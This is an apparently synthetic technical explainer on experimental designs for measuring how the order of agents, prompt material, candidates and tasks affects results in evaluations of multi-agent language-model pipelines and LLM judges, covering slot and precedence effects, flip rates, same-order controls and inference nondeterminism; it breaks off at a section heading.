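# Experimental designs for measuring order and position effects in evaluations of agent pipelines

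## Where order enters an agent pipeline

In an agent pipeline, several language-model agents work on one task and pass messages to one another. A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act, for instance by searching files or sending an email. In a simple pipeline, one agent gathers facts, another writes a draft, and a third checks it.

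When an agent receives messages from three others, the software has to paste them one after another into a single input. *MOC* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) contrasts this with a sum or an average, which is the same in any order. The position of a message in pasted text can affect how the model uses it. A pipeline's result can therefore change when the same agents, messages, tools or candidate answers are reordered, and a score from a single order may partly reflect an arbitrary choice, such as listing them alphabetically.

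Evaluators test a pipeline on a set of tasks. A task is one test case, with a given input and a success criterion, and a run is one execution of the pipeline on one task under one order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a single attempt at a task a "trial" and recommends several per task, since a model's output varies between attempts even when the setup is unchanged. A test program can grade computer code. For a summary or a piece of advice, evaluators often use another language model, an LLM judge, which may score an answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria) or compare two answers and pick the better one.

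From here on, we use one invented pipeline as an example. An employee submits a request, such as to buy a new scheduling tool. Four reviewer agents comment in turn: A on security, B on legal questions, C on cost and D on the effect on users. Each reads the request and all earlier comments. A fixed decider, also an agent, then reads all four comments and approves or rejects the request. The decider is part of the pipeline, unlike an LLM judge, which would grade the pipeline from outside. It always comes last, so only the four reviewers change places. K is the number of items that change places, here 4. An order is one complete arrangement of them, such as ABCD or CADB, and a slot is a place in the order.

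Companies run systems of this general shape. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialist agents that review a proposed software change and a coordinator that approves or blocks it, although the specialists work at the same time rather than in turn. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) put the same 5,760 invented credit applications through all 24 orders of four agent roles. With one large model, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% under one order to 93.2% under another.

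### Four things that can change places

The simplest case is the order of material within one prompt (the text a model receives in a single call), such as answer options, retrieved documents or tool descriptions. Here "the same content in another order" strictly means the same blocks, word for word, in different slots. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gives an agent a request and two tool listings, requires it to call exactly one tool, and repeats every trial with the listings swapped. In one condition the listings are identical, so the tools differ only by slot. *BiasBusters* (2025) gives an agent five interchangeable tools and runs each query five times, rotating the list between runs.

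Labels are easily confounded with position. If a multiple-choice option moves from the top of the list to the bottom and its letter changes from A to D, the evaluator cannot tell whether the slot or the letter made the difference. Shuffling also changes the content of material whose order carries meaning. The emails in a thread have dates, and a document that refers to "the table above" stops making sense when the table moves below it.

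Candidates shown to an LLM judge are also blocks inside a prompt, but they need separate treatment because the judge's answer refers to a slot. Suppose the judge sees answer X first and answer Y second, and picks the first. If the evaluator swaps the two and the judge picks the first again, the verdict has flipped from X to Y even though the chosen slot is the same. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts flips this way, as pairs where the judge selects the same slot in both orders. A judge that scores one answer at a time avoids candidate-order effects but still reads its rubric in order, so the evaluator can reorder the criteria instead. Sometimes the order of candidates is part of the task, because judging whether a revision improves on a draft requires knowing which came first.

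When agents act in turn, the evaluator can hold the agents, their instructions, the underlying models and the task constant, but not the messages, so two orders have "the same content" only in a looser sense. In the running example, reviewer C reads only the request under the order CABD but also reads three colleagues' comments under ABDC, so it will probably write something different. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) points out that in debates between agents, a new speaking order changes the conversation itself, so comparing two orders captures the total effect, including the resulting changes in what later speakers write.

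That total effect combines differences in the comments with differences in the order in which the decider reads them. An evaluator who wants to measure only the effect of reading order can have the four reviewers comment independently, save their comments, and shuffle them before the decider reads them. The experiment then tests how the order of material within a prompt affects the decision. If the reviewers normally comment in turn, though, the total effect is usually what matters to the pipeline's owner.

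Agents also need a particular order more often than other parts of a pipeline do. A writer needs the researcher's notes, so running the writer first tests a broken system. Guan and colleagues draw agents as points and messages as arrows between them, and let an agent run only after every agent it depends on has finished. An evaluator can vary the order only within these dependencies. For example, if a researcher must precede a writer, and a legal checker and a style checker must both follow the writer, only two of the 24 possible orders make sense.

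Survey designers face the same restriction. *Modeling and designs for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a questionnaire of six questions in which the first two always preceded the other four, and question 5 asked about an image shown in question 4. These constraints reduce the 720 possible orders to 24 (2 arrangements of the first two questions, times 24 of the other four, halved because question 4 must precede question 5). It helps to write down such constraints before choosing a design, because orders that violate them produce meaningless failures and because there may be far fewer valid orders to consider.

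Finally, the order of whole tasks can vary when one agent handles them in a continuing session. "The same content" then means the same task descriptions and grading in a different order. Most evaluations reset the agent between tasks, so task order has little chance to matter. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compares fresh sessions with continuing ones, in which conversation and files persist while an agent works through up to 20 assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone or up to 40 repairs to a software project. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) varies the task order itself, running its benchmarks in three orderings with the memory switched off and on.

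Some task orders are also invalid. For example, an agent cannot reschedule a meeting that no earlier task has created. Froger and colleagues order the smartphone tasks so that completing one as intended never makes a later one impossible, and they keep the software repairs in the order they occurred in the project's history.

### Slot effects, precedence effects and carryover

If the approval rate in the running example depends on the order of the reviewers, more than one pattern could explain it. Statisticians have met the same problem with tank mixtures of herbicides and with drugs taken in sequence. *Regression Models for Order-of-Addition Experiments* (Piepho and Williams, 2021) sets out the two main ways of describing such effects. One uses the absolute position of each component, and the other uses the order of each pair of components.

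A slot effect is a change in the outcome caused by which item is in which slot. Suppose the decider gives the most weight to the last comment it reads. A's security objection would then block more requests when A is in slot 4 than when A is in any other slot, even if no reviewer's comment changed across the 24 orders.

A precedence effect is a change in the outcome caused by one component running before another, regardless of their exact positions. Suppose A often demands an outside audit. If C, the cost reviewer, runs after A, its estimate includes the audit and the request looks expensive, but if C runs first, its estimate covers only what the employee asked for. C's estimate therefore includes the audit under both ACBD and BADC, even though A and C occupy different slots in the two orders, but not under CABD. A comes before C in 12 of the 24 possible orders, and in this example those 12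 would produce fewer approvals than the other 12. This account may be too simple for long chains, where two long comments between A and C could dilute A's influence. *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2018) allows for this with a model in which the effect of precedence can shrink as the distance grows.

With only two items, slot effects and precedence effects are the same, because A is first exactly when it comes before B. With three or more, the distinction affects what the pipeline's owner should do. A slot effect at the decider calls for changing how the decider receives the comments, while a precedence effect between A and C might be a good reason to put security before cost permanently.

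Carryover is the influence of what came earlier on what comes later. It is a mechanism by which order acts, whereas "slot" and "precedence" describe patterns in the results. In the audit example, carryover from A to C produces the precedence effect. In the example of the decider's last comment, there is no carryover between the reviewers. Froger and colleagues report a case from a continuing session in which an agent wrote a script to fetch contacts that stopped at 130 records. The script stayed on disk, and later tasks reused it without its limit being apparent. A task that needs the complete list can then fail for a reason unrelated to its difficulty, and it would not have encountered that script had it come first. Carryover can also occur between runs that should be separate, for instance through leftover files.

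### Why testing every order soon costs too much

K items can be arranged in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 orders, because any of the K items can take the first slot, any of the remaining K − 1 the second, and so on. This number grows quickly as K increases.

A hypothetical test set of 200 tasks, with each task run once under each order, can illustrate the cost. Cloudflare's full reviews, which used all the specialists, averaged $1.68 each, a realistic figure for one run. Using the same figure for every pipeline gives only a rough estimate, because a run with two reviewers would cost less than one with six.

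| Things to order (K) | Orders (K!) | Runs for 200 tasks | Cost at $1.68 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 400 | $672 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,200 | $2,016 |
| 4 | 24 | 4,800 | $8,064 |
| 5 | 120 | 24,000 | $40,320 |
| 6 | 720 | 144,000 | $241,920 |

A complete test of the four reviewers is somewhat expensive but affordable. A team might run it once before a launch but is unlikely to repeat it after each change to a prompt. The figures in the table also leave out repeated runs of the same order, which the evaluator needs in order to know how often the answer changes by chance. Two runs per order would double every cost in the table. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a session of 20 tasks has about 2.4 quintillion. Running them all is impractical, so with more than four or five items the evaluator has to choose a few orders to run.

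### What a fixed order does to a comparison

Testing only one order requires the fewest runs, and it can be enough. Anthropic advises that the agent in an evaluation should work much as it does in production, and if the company will always run its reviewers as ABCD, it needs only the score under ABCD. Testing one order becomes a problem when the evaluator wants a conclusion that also covers other orders, as evaluators usually do when they compare two systems.

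In an invented example, version 1 of the reviewer pipeline decides correctly on 80% of tasks when security comes first and on 70% otherwise, while version 2 decides correctly on 75% in any order. If both are tested only in the order ABCD, which puts security first, version 1 scores 5 points higher. But security comes first in only 6 of the 24 possible orders, so version 1 averages 72.5% over all of them, 2.5 points below version 2. Both results are correct, but the first holds only when security comes first, so an evaluator who reports it as "version 1 is better" has let the choice of order determine the conclusion.

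A judge can introduce the bias more directly. Suppose two systems are equally good and a judge picks the first answer it sees 60% of the time (again an invented figure). If the evaluation software always places system X first, X wins 60% of the comparisons. Adding more tasks only makes the evaluator more confident of a difference that does not exist.

Randomization means letting chance pick the order separately for each task. System X then comes first about half the time, gains from the judge's habit on those tasks, loses by it on the others, and wins 50% on average. In a single evaluation of 100 tasks, however, X might come first 57 times, which would raise its expected share of wins to 51.4%. Showing every pair in both orders, as Wang does with tool listings, removes this imbalance but doubles the number of runs.

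Randomizing the order makes the comparison fair, and sometimes that is enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) advises that random shuffling is sufficient when the only aim is to improve the correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings. But the 50% in the example doesn't show how strong the judge's position bias is, because a judge with no preference for either position would produce the same 50% as one that always picked the first answer. Randomizing turns the bias into noise in the individual verdicts, so a user who later shows that judge one pair of answers in one order still gets the full bias.

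To measure the effect, the evaluator has to record which order each run used and compare results between orders. Even then, random shuffling leaves few tasks for each order. With 200 tasks and 24 orders, each order gets about eight, far too few to tell a harmful order from one that happened to get a few difficult requests.

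## Choosing what to estimate and separating it from chance

An evaluator who has recorded the order of every run can summarise the results in several ways, which may lead to different conclusions about whether order matters. Suppose the reviewer pipeline approves 50 of 100 requests under ABCD and 50 of the same 100 under DCBA. The approval rate is the same, but ten requests may have gone from approved to rejected and ten others from rejected to approved, so that 20 employees got different answers under the two orders. This matters to someone who has to defend individual decisions, but not to someone who only budgets for the number of approvals. The evaluator therefore needs to know which decision a figure will inform and how much that figure would vary across repeated runs in the same order.

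### Measures and the decisions they serve

M(o) is the pipeline's true average score under order o, here the share of decisions it would get right over a very large number of tasks. A test with a few hundred tasks only estimates M(o). The table applies each measure to version 1 of the invented pipeline, which scores 80% when security (A) goes first and 70% otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Version 1 | Decision it serves |
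|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all orders | Sum of M(o) over all orders, divided by K! | 72.5% | Which of two systems to prefer when the order is arbitrary or will vary |
| Difference between two named orders | M(ABCD) − M(BACD) | 10 points | Whether to replace the present order with one particular alternative |
| Slot effect of A in slot 1 | Mean of M(o) over orders with A in slot 1, minus the mean over all orders | +7.5 points | Where to put one agent |
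| Precedence effect of A before C | Mean of M(o) over orders with A before C, minus the mean over orders with C before A | +5 points | Whether to make "security before cost" a rule |
| Variance across orders | Mean of (M(o) − mean over all orders)² | 18.75 (standard deviation 4.3 points) | How far to trust a score from one arbitrary order |
| Best-to-worst gap | Largest M(o) minus smallest M(o) | 10 points | How much an unlucky order could cost |
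| Flip rate | Share of tasks whose answer changes across the orders tried | At least 10% for ABCD and BACD | Whether to rely on individual decisions |

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance between the score under one randomly picked order and the mean over all orders. A team that tests version 1 in a single arbitrary order will therefore typically get a score about 4 points from that mean, even without any error from chance.

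Slot and precedence effects overlap. In version 1, the score depends only on whether security (A) goes first. The precedence effect of A before C is still 5 points, because A comes before C in all six orders that start with A. The effects of A before B and of A before D are also 5 points, and this equality is a clue that the cause is A's slot. If instead the pipeline scores 80% whenever A comes before C and 70% otherwise, as might happen if C has to price an audit that A requires, the precedence effect is 10 points for A and C but only 3.3 points for A and B or A and D. The average score also declines as A moves back, from 80% in slot 1 to 76.7%, 73.3% and 70% in slots 2 to 4. An evaluator who looked only at slots might wrongly attribute that decline to how the decider reads.

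The flip rate is in the table's last row because it can't be calculated from average scores. If a share b of tasks succeeds only under one order and a share c only under the other, the orders' success rates differ by b − c, while the flip rate is b + c. Task outcomes can also flip between runs when nothing has changed. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that two runs of the same web agent can have nearly identical success rates while disagreeing on a meaningful fraction of tasks. It runs everything three times and gives the share of tasks that succeed at least once and the share that succeed every time. The first share minus the second is the flip rate for success across the three runs.

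With more than two orders, an evaluator can define the flip rate in two ways. The any-change flip rate is the share of tasks with at least two different answers among all the orders tried. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two of those orders, picked at random, give different answers on a task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines "flip rate" differently, as the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the majority verdict on the same question. This rate averaged 13.6% for two judges over 50 trials per question, but it mixes order effects with chance because Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers between trials.

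When answers are free text, the evaluator must also decide what counts as a different answer. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) audited 18 models that accept both text and images, and found that reordering changed the wording of 81% to 99% of free-form answers. Having another model check whether the meaning had changed lowered this figure by 10 to 90 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. For the reviewer pipeline, it is enough to compare the verdicts ("approve" or "reject") and ignore the explanations.

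### Counting the results of a swap before a judge

In a paired swap, a judge compares answers X and Y twice, once with X shown first and once with Y shown first. Each verdict can be for the first slot, for the second slot or, if the rules allow it, a tie. The nine possible combinations fall into four kinds of result. The shares in the right-hand column come from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, in which GPT-5-mini compared 1,200 pairs of summaries, reading the news article before comparing two summaries of it.

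| Result | Verdict with X first, then with Y first | Meaning | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same candidate both times (w) | First, second; or second, first | One candidate wins in both orders | 48.2% |
| Same slot both times (s) | First, first; or second, second | The winner changes from one candidate to the other | 12.8% |
| Tie both times (t) | Tie, tie | Consistent, but without a winner | 12.6% |
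| Tie once (u) | A tie in one order and either slot in the other | The judge has a preference in only one order | 26.4% |

This judge's "inconsistency" rate depends on how it is defined. Counting only full reversals, s, gives 12.8%. Dividing the reversals by the pairs in which the judge named a winner both times, s / (w + s), gives 20.9%. Counting every change, s + u, gives 39.2%. Each figure is correct, but a reader who sees only one of them, labeled "inconsistency", can't tell which it is.

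The choice of what to count as inconsistency can even reverse a conclusion. When the same judge could not call a tie, it picked the same slot twice on 27.1% of pairs. Allowing ties either cut its inconsistency to 12.8% or raised it to 39.2%, depending on what the evaluator counts. Ties also make it easy to look consistent, since a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself. It therefore helps to report w, the share of pairs for which the judge supplied a usable winner, next to any inconsistency figure.

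Other published figures follow different rules. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts a pair as inconsistent unless swapping the order exactly inverts the verdict, and reports rates from 25.3% to 76.2% for three small models. If a tie has the value zero, this rule counts a tie in only one order as inconsistent and a tie in both orders as consistent, so it corresponds to s + u. *BayesJudge* (2026) excludes ties and consistent pairs. Of the remaining pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot both times in 83% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 87%. These percentages are similar, but the counts differ widely, at 273 pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 794 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

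A judge that guesses at random and cannot call ties names the same candidate in both orders half the time. *mimeo* (2026) points out that one half is the wrong baseline when ties are allowed, because chance agreement then depends on how often the judge calls them. If a guessing judge calls a tie with probability r and otherwise picks either slot equally often, its two verdicts agree with probability r² + (1 − r)²/2. This is 36% for a judge that calls ties a fifth of the time and 66% for one that calls them four fifths of the time.

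A single pair in which the judge chooses the same slot in both orders is also weak evidence of position lock, because a judge that guesses and never declares a tie does this half the time. But a guessing judge picks the first slot twice about as often as it picks the second slot twice, whereas a judge locked to one slot produces only one of these patterns. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measure this imbalance as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. Without ties, this distance is half the difference between the shares of "first, first" and "second, second" pairs.

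A value near zero on Norman and colleagues' measure of position bias doesn't show that order is harmless, because favoring the first slot on some pairs can cancel out favoring the second on others. In the study of news summaries, GPT-4o-mini had to choose a winner, and it picked the first slot in both orders on 10.7% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 17.3%. Its position bias by this measure is only 0.033, although the winner changed with the order on 28% of pairs.

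### Why identical runs give different answers

All these measures can be above zero even when order has no effect, because a pipeline's answers also change by chance. Many evaluators try to prevent these chance changes by setting the model's temperature to 0. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next one, and at 0 it always picks the token with the highest score. The same input should then always produce the same text.

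In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same request, even at temperature 0. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

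The cause is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different sequence can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the sequence of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly the same score, a change in those digits can change which token ranks first. The model then continues from a different text. The effect of batch size is erratic. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a fixed prompt gave a different text in a batch of 8 copies than it did alone, but the same text in batches of 32 and 128.

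Sending requests one at a time removes the influence of other users but not all variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) does this and still finds differences, which arise when the server reuses stored calculations for the start of a prompt. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, after which all 1,000 texts were identical. Only people who run the model themselves can use this fix, and it raised the time in a speed test from 26 to 42 seconds.

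Some models don't offer the setting. Paruchuri and colleagues left it out for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) because the companies' interfaces reject it. Reasoning also seems to add variation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, across three passes with identical prompts, 1.6% to 4.3% of verdicts changed for two judges that don't reason first, compared with 11.2% to 14.9% for two that do.

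Agent pipelines have more sources of randomness. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how one different token can lead to a different search query or tool call, which returns different information for every later step. Web pages, databases and the time can also change between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 may not help much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated agent evaluations ten times with identical settings and found that variance at temperature 0 was never lower and sometimes higher than at the higher temperature.

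### The same-order control

Evaluators have to measure chance variation because they can't assume it is zero. In a same-order control, they run one unchanged order several times on the same tasks and calculate the same statistic as for the reordered runs. If the experiment compares six orders, the control needs six runs of one order.

The more times an agent runs a task, the more likely its answer is to change at least once by chance. Suppose an agent that approves or rejects requests gives its usual answer 95% of the time, independently on each run. The chance that it gives that answer on six runs in a row is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. On the other 26% of tasks, at least one of the six answers differs even though the order stayed the same. An evaluator who ran six different orders and saw a flip rate of 26% would therefore have found no evidence of an order effect.

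| Unchanged runs per task | Tasks with at least one change | Disagreement between two randomly picked runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 71% | 9.5% |

More runs create more opportunities for a change, so the any-change flip rate can only rise as the evaluator adds orders, whether the changes come from order or from chance. A flip rate of 30% over 24 orders may therefore indicate a steadier pipeline than 20% over two. If the evaluator picks the orders at random, the expected pairwise disagreement is the same for 3 orders as for 24, and extra orders only make the estimate more precise. Pairwise disagreement is therefore better for comparing studies, while the any-change rate is useful in practice for judging whether an answer could change at all. Anyone who reports the any-change rate should also give the number of orders.

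In either case, the figure to report is the excess over the control, which Paruchuri and colleagues define as the flip rate across different orders minus the flip rate across the same number of repeats of one order. On one set of medical questions, Gemini Flash 3 changed its answer on 21% of questions across six orders of the evidence and on 15% across six identical runs, an excess of 6 percentage points. If they had compared the six orders with only two identical runs, the control rate would probably have been much lower and the apparent effect of order much larger.

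They warn against reading the excess as the share of individual flips that order caused. A task that would have flipped by chance anyway is counted only once, even if order also affects it, and the estimate can even be negative when chance variation dominates.

For pairwise disagreement, the excess equals the square of the difference in approval probability between the two orders. Suppose the pipeline approves a request with probability p under one order and q under the other. Two runs under different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs under the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first order and 2q(1 − q) for the second, which averages p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the different-order probability gives (p − q)². With p = 0.95 and q = 0.75, runs disagree 27.5% of the time under different orders and 23.5% of the time on average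 under the same order. The excess is 4 percentage points, or 0.04, which is the square of the 0.20 shift in approval probability. Because a square can't be negative, shifts in opposite directions on different tasks don't cancel when the evaluator averages over tasks.

This works only if the control includes both orders. If the evaluator repeated only the first order, where the pipeline is very predictable, the control would be 9.5% and the excess would be 18 points. Most of that excess would arise because the pipeline is less predictable under the other order. Where the budget allows, it is better to repeat several orders a few times each than one order many times.

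The control must also include every source of chance in the main experiment. If the reviewers write new comments in each reordered run, they should also do so in each control run. If the evaluator shuffles saved comments and reruns only the decider, only the decider needs repeating in the control. Mixing the control runs with the reordered runs is safer than leaving them until the end, because a busier server or an unannounced model update could otherwise look like an effect of order.

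Consistent verdicts in a control that repeats identical inputs don't show whether order matters, because a judge that always picks the first answer would also be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the two with the largest position biases almost always repeated their verdicts on identical inputs.

### Why the best-to-worst gap is usually too large

Chance distorts the best-to-worst gap more than the other measures of average scores, because the evaluator selects the two most extreme results. Suppose a pipeline is correct on 70% of tasks in each of its 24 orders, so the true gap is zero. An evaluator tests each order on a separate random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Among 24 independent scores that follow a bell curve, the highest and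 lowest are on average 3.9 standard errors apart. The expected gap is therefore 3.9 × 4.6, or about 18 points, with the "best" order near 79% and the "worst" near 61%.

The gap expected from chance alone grows with the number of orders. With the same 100 tasks per order, it is about 5 points for two orders and 12 for six. Adding tasks shrinks the gap slowly, since halving it takes four times as many tasks.

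Using the same tasks for every order is more effective. With separate samples, the scores differ partly because some samples contain harder requests and partly because the pipeline's answers vary between runs. When every order gets the same tasks, a hard request lowers all 24 scores and drops out of the comparison, so only the variation between runs remains. If the pipeline gives its usual answer 95% of the time on every task, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or 2.2 points, and the expected gap is about 8.5 points instead of 18. If its answers never varied between runs, the gap would be zero.

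*MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for agents, shows how much reusing the same questions reduces chance variation. Across six unchanged runs at temperature 0 on the same 1,540 questions, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84 points, or 13 questions. If each run had used a separate random sample of 1,540 questions, that gap would have been about 2.7 points on average.

Running every order on the same tasks reduces the inflation from chance but doesn't remove it, so a published gap between the best and worst orders still needs a control. Paruchuri and colleagues report an average accuracy of 62.9% for a single run, 58.0% when they chose the worst of six orders after seeing the results, and 67.4% when they chose the best. Part of that 9.4-point gap between best and worst would probably have appeared if they had run one order six times. The variance across orders is easier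 to correct because the evaluator can estimate the part due to chance and subtract it.

An evaluator who wants to adopt the best order can avoid overestimating its score by choosing the order on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another. If the order came first through luck, its score will usually fall back towards the average on the second set.

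## How much prompt order changes model answers

Order effects are easiest to study inside a single prompt, because an evaluator can move a block of text without changing its wording. The results also matter for pipelines, because the decider in the running example reads four comments in one prompt, and an agent reads its list of tools the same way.

Lu and colleagues (2022) found that a model's performance depends on the order of the worked examples in its prompt. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) found a similar effect for the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models many documents, only one of which contained the answer, and found that models often failed to use that document when it was in the middle. Researchers now call this effect "lost in the middle". Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*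 that it could lower GPT-3.5's performance by more than 20 percentage points.

Order also affects models newer than GPT-3.5. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick the most relevant of several passages. Shuffling the passages lowered its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers, from 0.49 to 0.45. They also asked GPT-4o mini whether a son who builds Lego castles or a daughter who designs Lego gardens is smarter, and it picked whichever child came first in the answer options. Someone who saw only one of the two orders might have suspected gender bias. But the researchers ran each order only once, so chance could also explain the switch.

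### Moving the right answer from slot to slot

Li and colleagues tested whether newer models' answers still depend on where the correct option appears. They used about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and ran each question four times, with the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the results can't separate the effect of an option's position from that of its letter.

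The models answered either directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step", in each case with and without five worked examples. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst slots, in percentage points. The last column gives the largest gap among Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with the step-by-step prompt and no examples. The number after "Qwen3" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

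| Model | At once | At once, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples | Largest gap in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 27.5 (Japanese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
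| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The table clearly supports this for the step up from Qwen3-1.7B, but shows no steady decline after that. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B when they answered immediately without examples.

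The prompt often made more difference than the size of the model. In English, all eight models had gaps of about 5 points or less with the plain step-by-step prompt. Worked examples sometimes widened the gap, and Li and colleagues suggest that examples can add bias, for instance if their correct answers are unevenly spread over the answer letters. A small gap in English is also little evidence of a small gap in other languages. With the same prompt, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic.

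In a second experiment, they put the one document containing the answer in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place among 19 irrelevant ones. The gaps were mostly smaller, from 1.2 to 9.8 points depending on the model and language. Most models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end, whereas the first slot was generally best for answer options.

Some of the document gaps may be due to chance. In English, six of the eight models had gaps between 2.1 and 2.8 points, and each slot's score came from 500 questions. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, the best and worst of five runs with the same prompt order on 500 questions will differ by about 2.3 points. Li and colleagues report no same-order control, which could show whether chance explains the gaps. The same calculation for the 14,000 English multiple-choice questions gives only about 0.4 points, so chance can't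 explain most of the gaps in the table.

Reasoning models showed the least position bias. When Li and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, accuracy became nearly equal across positions. They describe thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias", which is a broad conclusion to draw from two models by one company, especially since DeepSeek-V4 showed little bias on the multiple-choice questions even without reasoning. Among 65 document questions on which reasoning improved DeepSeek-V3.2's answers, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% and had overlooked the most relevant document in 28%.

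### Why single answers still flip

Paruchuri and colleagues' results look much worse, even though they also let the commercial models reason before answering. They gave 18 models each task in six orders and counted the tasks on which the answer changed at least once. They used 12 sets of tasks covering five kinds of material, and removed picture questions that referred to an image by its position.

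| What changed places | Flip rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flip rate, mean of 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 11% | 36% |
| Passages of evidence | 13% | 41% |
| Ranked documents | 8% | 26% |
| Images | 10% | 24% |
| Text and images together | 25% | 50% |

When the prompt order changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer least often, on 13.4% of tasks averaged over the five kinds of material. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its answer on 17% and ChatGPT 5.5 on 19%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, did so on 62%.

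Some of the answer changes seen when a prompt is reordered are due to chance. Paruchuri and colleagues ran their same-order control, which repeats the identical prompt, on only two Gemini models. At temperature 0, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 10% of questions about sets of medical images across six orders, compared with 3% across six identical runs. On medical questions with written evidence, the figures were 20% and 11%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, between 51% and 75% of the flip rate remained after subtracting the control's rate.

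The excess shrinks at higher temperatures because identical runs then disagree more often too. When answer options were reordered, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average excess fell from 5.2 percentage points at temperature 0 to 1.7 at higher settings. Order still mattered at those settings, since a separate estimate of how much accuracy changes between orders, corrected for this randomness, fell only from 13.4 to 10.2 points.

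Accuracy can stay nearly flat across prompt orders even when the flip rate is above 10%, because flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. A change from one wrong answer to another also counts as a flip but doesn't affect accuracy.

The tasks differ as well. The 19 extra documents in Li and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with the question, so a model only had to find the relevant document. Many of the tasks in the 18-model audit require combining several passages or images, and some don't include enough evidence to establish the answer. Order plausibly matters more when it is unclear how a model should weigh the material it is given.

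The effect of additional reasoning fits this explanation. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, its flip rate on the medical evidence questions fell from 41% to 28%. On MMLU-Pro, where it answered about 93% of questions correctly, the flip rate stayed at about 11%. Reasoning reduces order sensitivity on some tasks, but a reasoning model may still be sensitive to order.

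Changing the prompt was even less dependable. Paruchuri and colleagues had the models rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On the medical questions, this lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% but raised the smaller Gemini Flash 3's rate from 26% to 30%. It made no difference for either model on mathematical questions with pictures.

A model's stated confidence does not reliably show whether its answer will flip when the prompt order changes. In a test on medical questions, seven models received the evidence in parts and gave their confidence after each part. Stating 90% confidence implies a 10% risk of being wrong. The flip rate exceeded the implied risk by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 points for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Running a prompt twice and checking for disagreement gave a more useful warning, though on text tasks it caught only 47% to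 80% of the answers that flipped across six orders.

### When the model has to read everything

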